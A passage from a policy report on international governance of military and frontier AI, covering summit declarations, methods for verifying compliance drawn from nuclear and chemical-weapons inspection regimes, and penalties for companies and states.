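The same two countries started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The principles, which are not legally binding, include human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The endorsing countries also agreed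 to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security permits.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as a set of non-binding practices and principles, based on Pentagon policies, for all military uses of AI. Under the revised version of November 2023, states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", a phrase that reappears in Senator Gillibrand's bill. This oversight is closer to authorisation than anything in the CCW draft, and it could cover the target-ranking software in Case B. But the officials would again work for the government that wants the system. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

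On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which concerns AI in general. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The developer in Case A might share a warning about its model under the Paris Call, but nobody could use the call to stop a release. The call would not apply to the drone maker in Case C unless it signed.

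On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His proposal is the only one of these initiatives that includes an outside overseer, but a secretary-general can't create such a body or give it powers over states. The framework may not cover armed forces either, since UN members limited the scientific panel on AI they set up in 2025 to non-military matters. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

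## Checking compliance and enforcing decisions

Guterres's independent overseer, or a national authority that licensed AI developers, would need ways to check compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Governments could use five of them without the suspected country's cooperation: remote sensing (mainly satellite images), whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need that country's consent. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses, depends on how manufacturers build them.

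Wasil and colleagues do not cover checks on how people use finished AI systems, which they leave to future research. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to authorise military AI, because an authorisation covers how the armed forces use a system.

### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a company or ministry says it has and does | Whether the statement is true or complete | Low |
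| Records of chips and data centres | Who owns the chips, where they are and how much training they could do | What the chips computed | Low to medium |
| Evaluators inside a company | How staff test and use models before release | What happens in projects they cannot enter | High |
| Audits of logs | Which jobs the known computers ran | What other computers did | Medium to high |
| On-site inspection | Which equipment and software are there that day | What happens between visits | High |
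| Whistleblowers | Facts that only insiders know, including intentions | That all is well when nobody reports anything | Low for the organisation, but risky for the person |

Declarations are weak evidence on their own, but inspectors can compare them with what they find. An authority can also punish a false declaration without proving that harm followed.

Chip records are the most developed of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. They consider tracing export documents unintrusive but not very effective, and on-site inspection effective but intrusive. One method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, rates well on both counts. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies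 within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 kilometres away. The method does not show what the chip is being used for. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Evaluators inside a company can learn things that the company might leave out of a report, such as an argument among its engineers about a worrying test result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by stationing inspectors permanently in data centres. It cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless federal inspectors are on site. Long placements can make inspectors too friendly with the staff, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant.

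Logs can show how a developer trained a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review the code and data from a training run, for instance to enforce a limit on AI-generated text. Inspectors would also need some assurance that the logs were accurate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose comparing the logs with independent measurements, such as a data centre's power use, or rerunning part of the training to see whether it gives the same result. They warn that monitoring devices on or around the chips need much more development before states can rely on them.

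Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues report that three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million. Money would be less useful to a soldier who faced prison for revealing secrets, so a law on military AI would have to name someone with a security clearance to whom soldiers could lawfully report.

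On-site inspection is also possible now, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. This would be easier for a national regulator with a right of entry than for rival states, which would have to accept the most foreign inspectors in the early years, when they trusted each other least.

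### Training runs and fielded weapons

A large training run is easier to observe than most software because it needs so much equipment for so long. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, draws about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could find most sites of this size, mainly by satellite, if nobody tried to conceal them. That conclusion rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Training the frontier model in Case A would occupy the whole site for about 295 days, whereas the contractor's further training in Case B would take about four hours and training the drone's model in Case C would take less than a second.

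A developer could train the frontier model faster with more chips, but the site would be larger and easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has located the data centres that house only 15% of the total. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would cover the developer in Case A but not the drone maker in Case C.

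Once a drone is in service, a software setting alone may determine whether an operator must approve each target. Inspectors cannot distinguish otherwise identical drones with different settings by viewing satellite images or counting the drones.

An inspector who can connect a computer to the drone can also check whether it runs the approved software. The authority that approved the software could keep its cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the drone's software gives the same code, it is the approved version. Inspectors would not have to check every drone. If 5% of a large fleet ran unapproved software, a random check of 60 drones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the result would hold only for the day of the check, because a routine update can replace the software afterwards. A matching code also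 doesn't show how well the software distinguishes army lorries from civilian ones. Measuring that requires tests on a range.

This check suits a national inspectorate, which can examine the approved version first. Foreign inspectors would have nothing to compare with unless the army had shown them that version. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several countries to verify military AI together instead of each checking itself, but accepts that some autonomous weapons would inherently resist verification. It suggests limits on computing power as one enforceable measure, but these would hardly affect a drone whose model takes so little computing power to train. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a speculative idea for devices that would lock a civilian drone if someone used it for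 a military purpose.

In Case A, inspectors can observe how the planning assistant is trained but would struggle to check how it is used. Suppose the ministry has authorised it for office work only, and staff hold a million conversations with it each month. Inspectors with security clearances read 300 conversations chosen at random and find no questions about targets. They can then be 95% confident that less than 1% of the month's conversations include such questions, but that could still be almost 10,000 conversations. Software that searched all the logs for place names and weapons would probably find more, and the inspectors could read the conversations it flagged.

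### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA works much like an auditor. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the plant's books. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50, ships 60 and has 89.5 left, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors have to judge whether normal error could explain the difference. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

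Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. In 2024 it made a similar number of visits to more than 1,300 sites, an average of a little over two per site. Inspectors go more often where the danger is greater. The agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, roughly what a bomb might need.

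Checking the sites Iraq had declared was not enough, because it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since drawn on much broader information about each state's nuclear activities, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. An AI inspectorate would also need to look beyond the data centres on its list.

The seals, cameras and stocktaking would also work well for AI chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers. Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing by comparing the operations a data centre could have performed with those its owner declared. In 30 days, the 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations. A 1% error in the accounts would be about 10²³ operations, more than the contractor in Case B needs for all its further training. Inspectors could therefore use such accounts to detect an undeclared frontier model, but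 not undeclared targeting software.

Inventory checks would not work at all for finished models. They can detect uranium taken from a plant because the stock shrinks, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

Iran shows how much the method depends on access. Before its nuclear sites were attacked in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. A year later, inspectors had not returned to the damaged sites, and the IAEA (2026) said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify. An interim peace accord in June 2026 was supposed to let inspectors back in. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief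 says*, reported that their first task would be to check whether the old seals were intact.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty that 193 states have joined. Its inspectors, unlike the IAEA's, deal with weapons as well as civilian industry.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. National authorities do much of this work. Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, licenses anyone who works with the most toxic chemicals and secures access for international inspectors, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. AI oversight could be divided the same way, with a national regulator licensing the developer in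 Case A and an international body checking a sample of its declarations.

By the end of August 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons (UNIDIR, 2026). Members had destroyed 74 former weapons plants and converted 23 to peaceful uses. The OPCW also inspects civilian industry, and made 241 such visits in 2019. Inspectors tour the factory, agree a plan, examine the equipment and review the records. They visit more often where the chemicals are more dangerous, and an AI body could likewise inspect more dangerous models more often.

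The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the country. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. That compromise would have to change for AI, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

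No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would probably face a challenge in return, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. In 2025 the head of the OPCW reminded members that its secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the treaty (OPCW, 2025). An AI body should have the power to choose some sites at random, so that an inspection does not have to begin with an accusation.

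### Penalties for companies

Fines are the easiest penalty to adjust to the offence. The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Even that might not deter a company that expected to earn far more by releasing its model before its competitors.

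Suspending a licence stops the activity, but it works quickly only on models that the company runs on its own servers, as with the June 2026 export order. Excluding a company from government contracts is probably the strongest threat against the contractor in Case B and the drone maker in Case C, because they may have few other customers. Exclusion would also hurt the ministry if no other company made the product.

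A government could also refuse to let a developer buy more advanced chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. This would hurt a frontier developer within a year or two, as its rivals bought newer chips, but would not stop it from using the chips it already had. It would barely affect the drone maker. Trade measures, such as the import bans used to enforce jurisdictional certification, affect whole countries, so they punish many firms that have done nothing wrong.

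Publicising violations costs almost nothing and can warn customers, but it works best on companies that depend on public trust. It also requires good evidence, because an authority that wrongly accuses a company can do lasting damage. Wasil and colleagues want all these penalties to be proportionate, so that smuggling a few chips is punished less severely than an illegal training run.

### When an army or a great power breaks the rules

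Most of these penalties make little sense against a state's own armed forces. A fine would move money from one part of the government to another, and nobody can exclude a defence ministry from defence contracts. Britain's workplace safety regulator cannot prosecute the Ministry of Defence. After three soldiers died on a training march in Wales in 2013, the regulator issued a Crown censure, which carried no penalty but formally found that there was enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction if the ministry could have been prosecuted.

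Withdrawing a weapon's authorisation would have more effect, provided commanders obeyed, and those who disobeyed could face military discipline. A legislature can also withhold money. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress held back a quarter of Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. In Case C, a legislature could refuse to pay for more drones until inspectors had checked the software of those in service.

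International bodies have even less power over states. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but its air force used nerve agent in March 2017. The treaty organisation's investigators took until 2020 to attribute those attacks to the Syrian air force. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first formal accusation of its kind against a member. In 2021 the members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. The UN Security Council could have imposed sanctions, but Russia used its vetoes to protect Syria, its ally.

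A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against itself. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW confirmed which chemical was used but did not say who was responsible. Britain blamed Russia, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian officials. The expulsions and separate sanctions penalised Russia but could not force it to admit inspectors.

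Great powers have accepted inspections when they could inspect each other. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Neither could fine the other, but each knew that if it cheated, the other might build more weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A treaty restricting the drone in Case C would probably rely on the same threat. If one great power broke the treaty, its rivals could respond by fielding similar drones, but that would end the restrictions they wanted to enforce.
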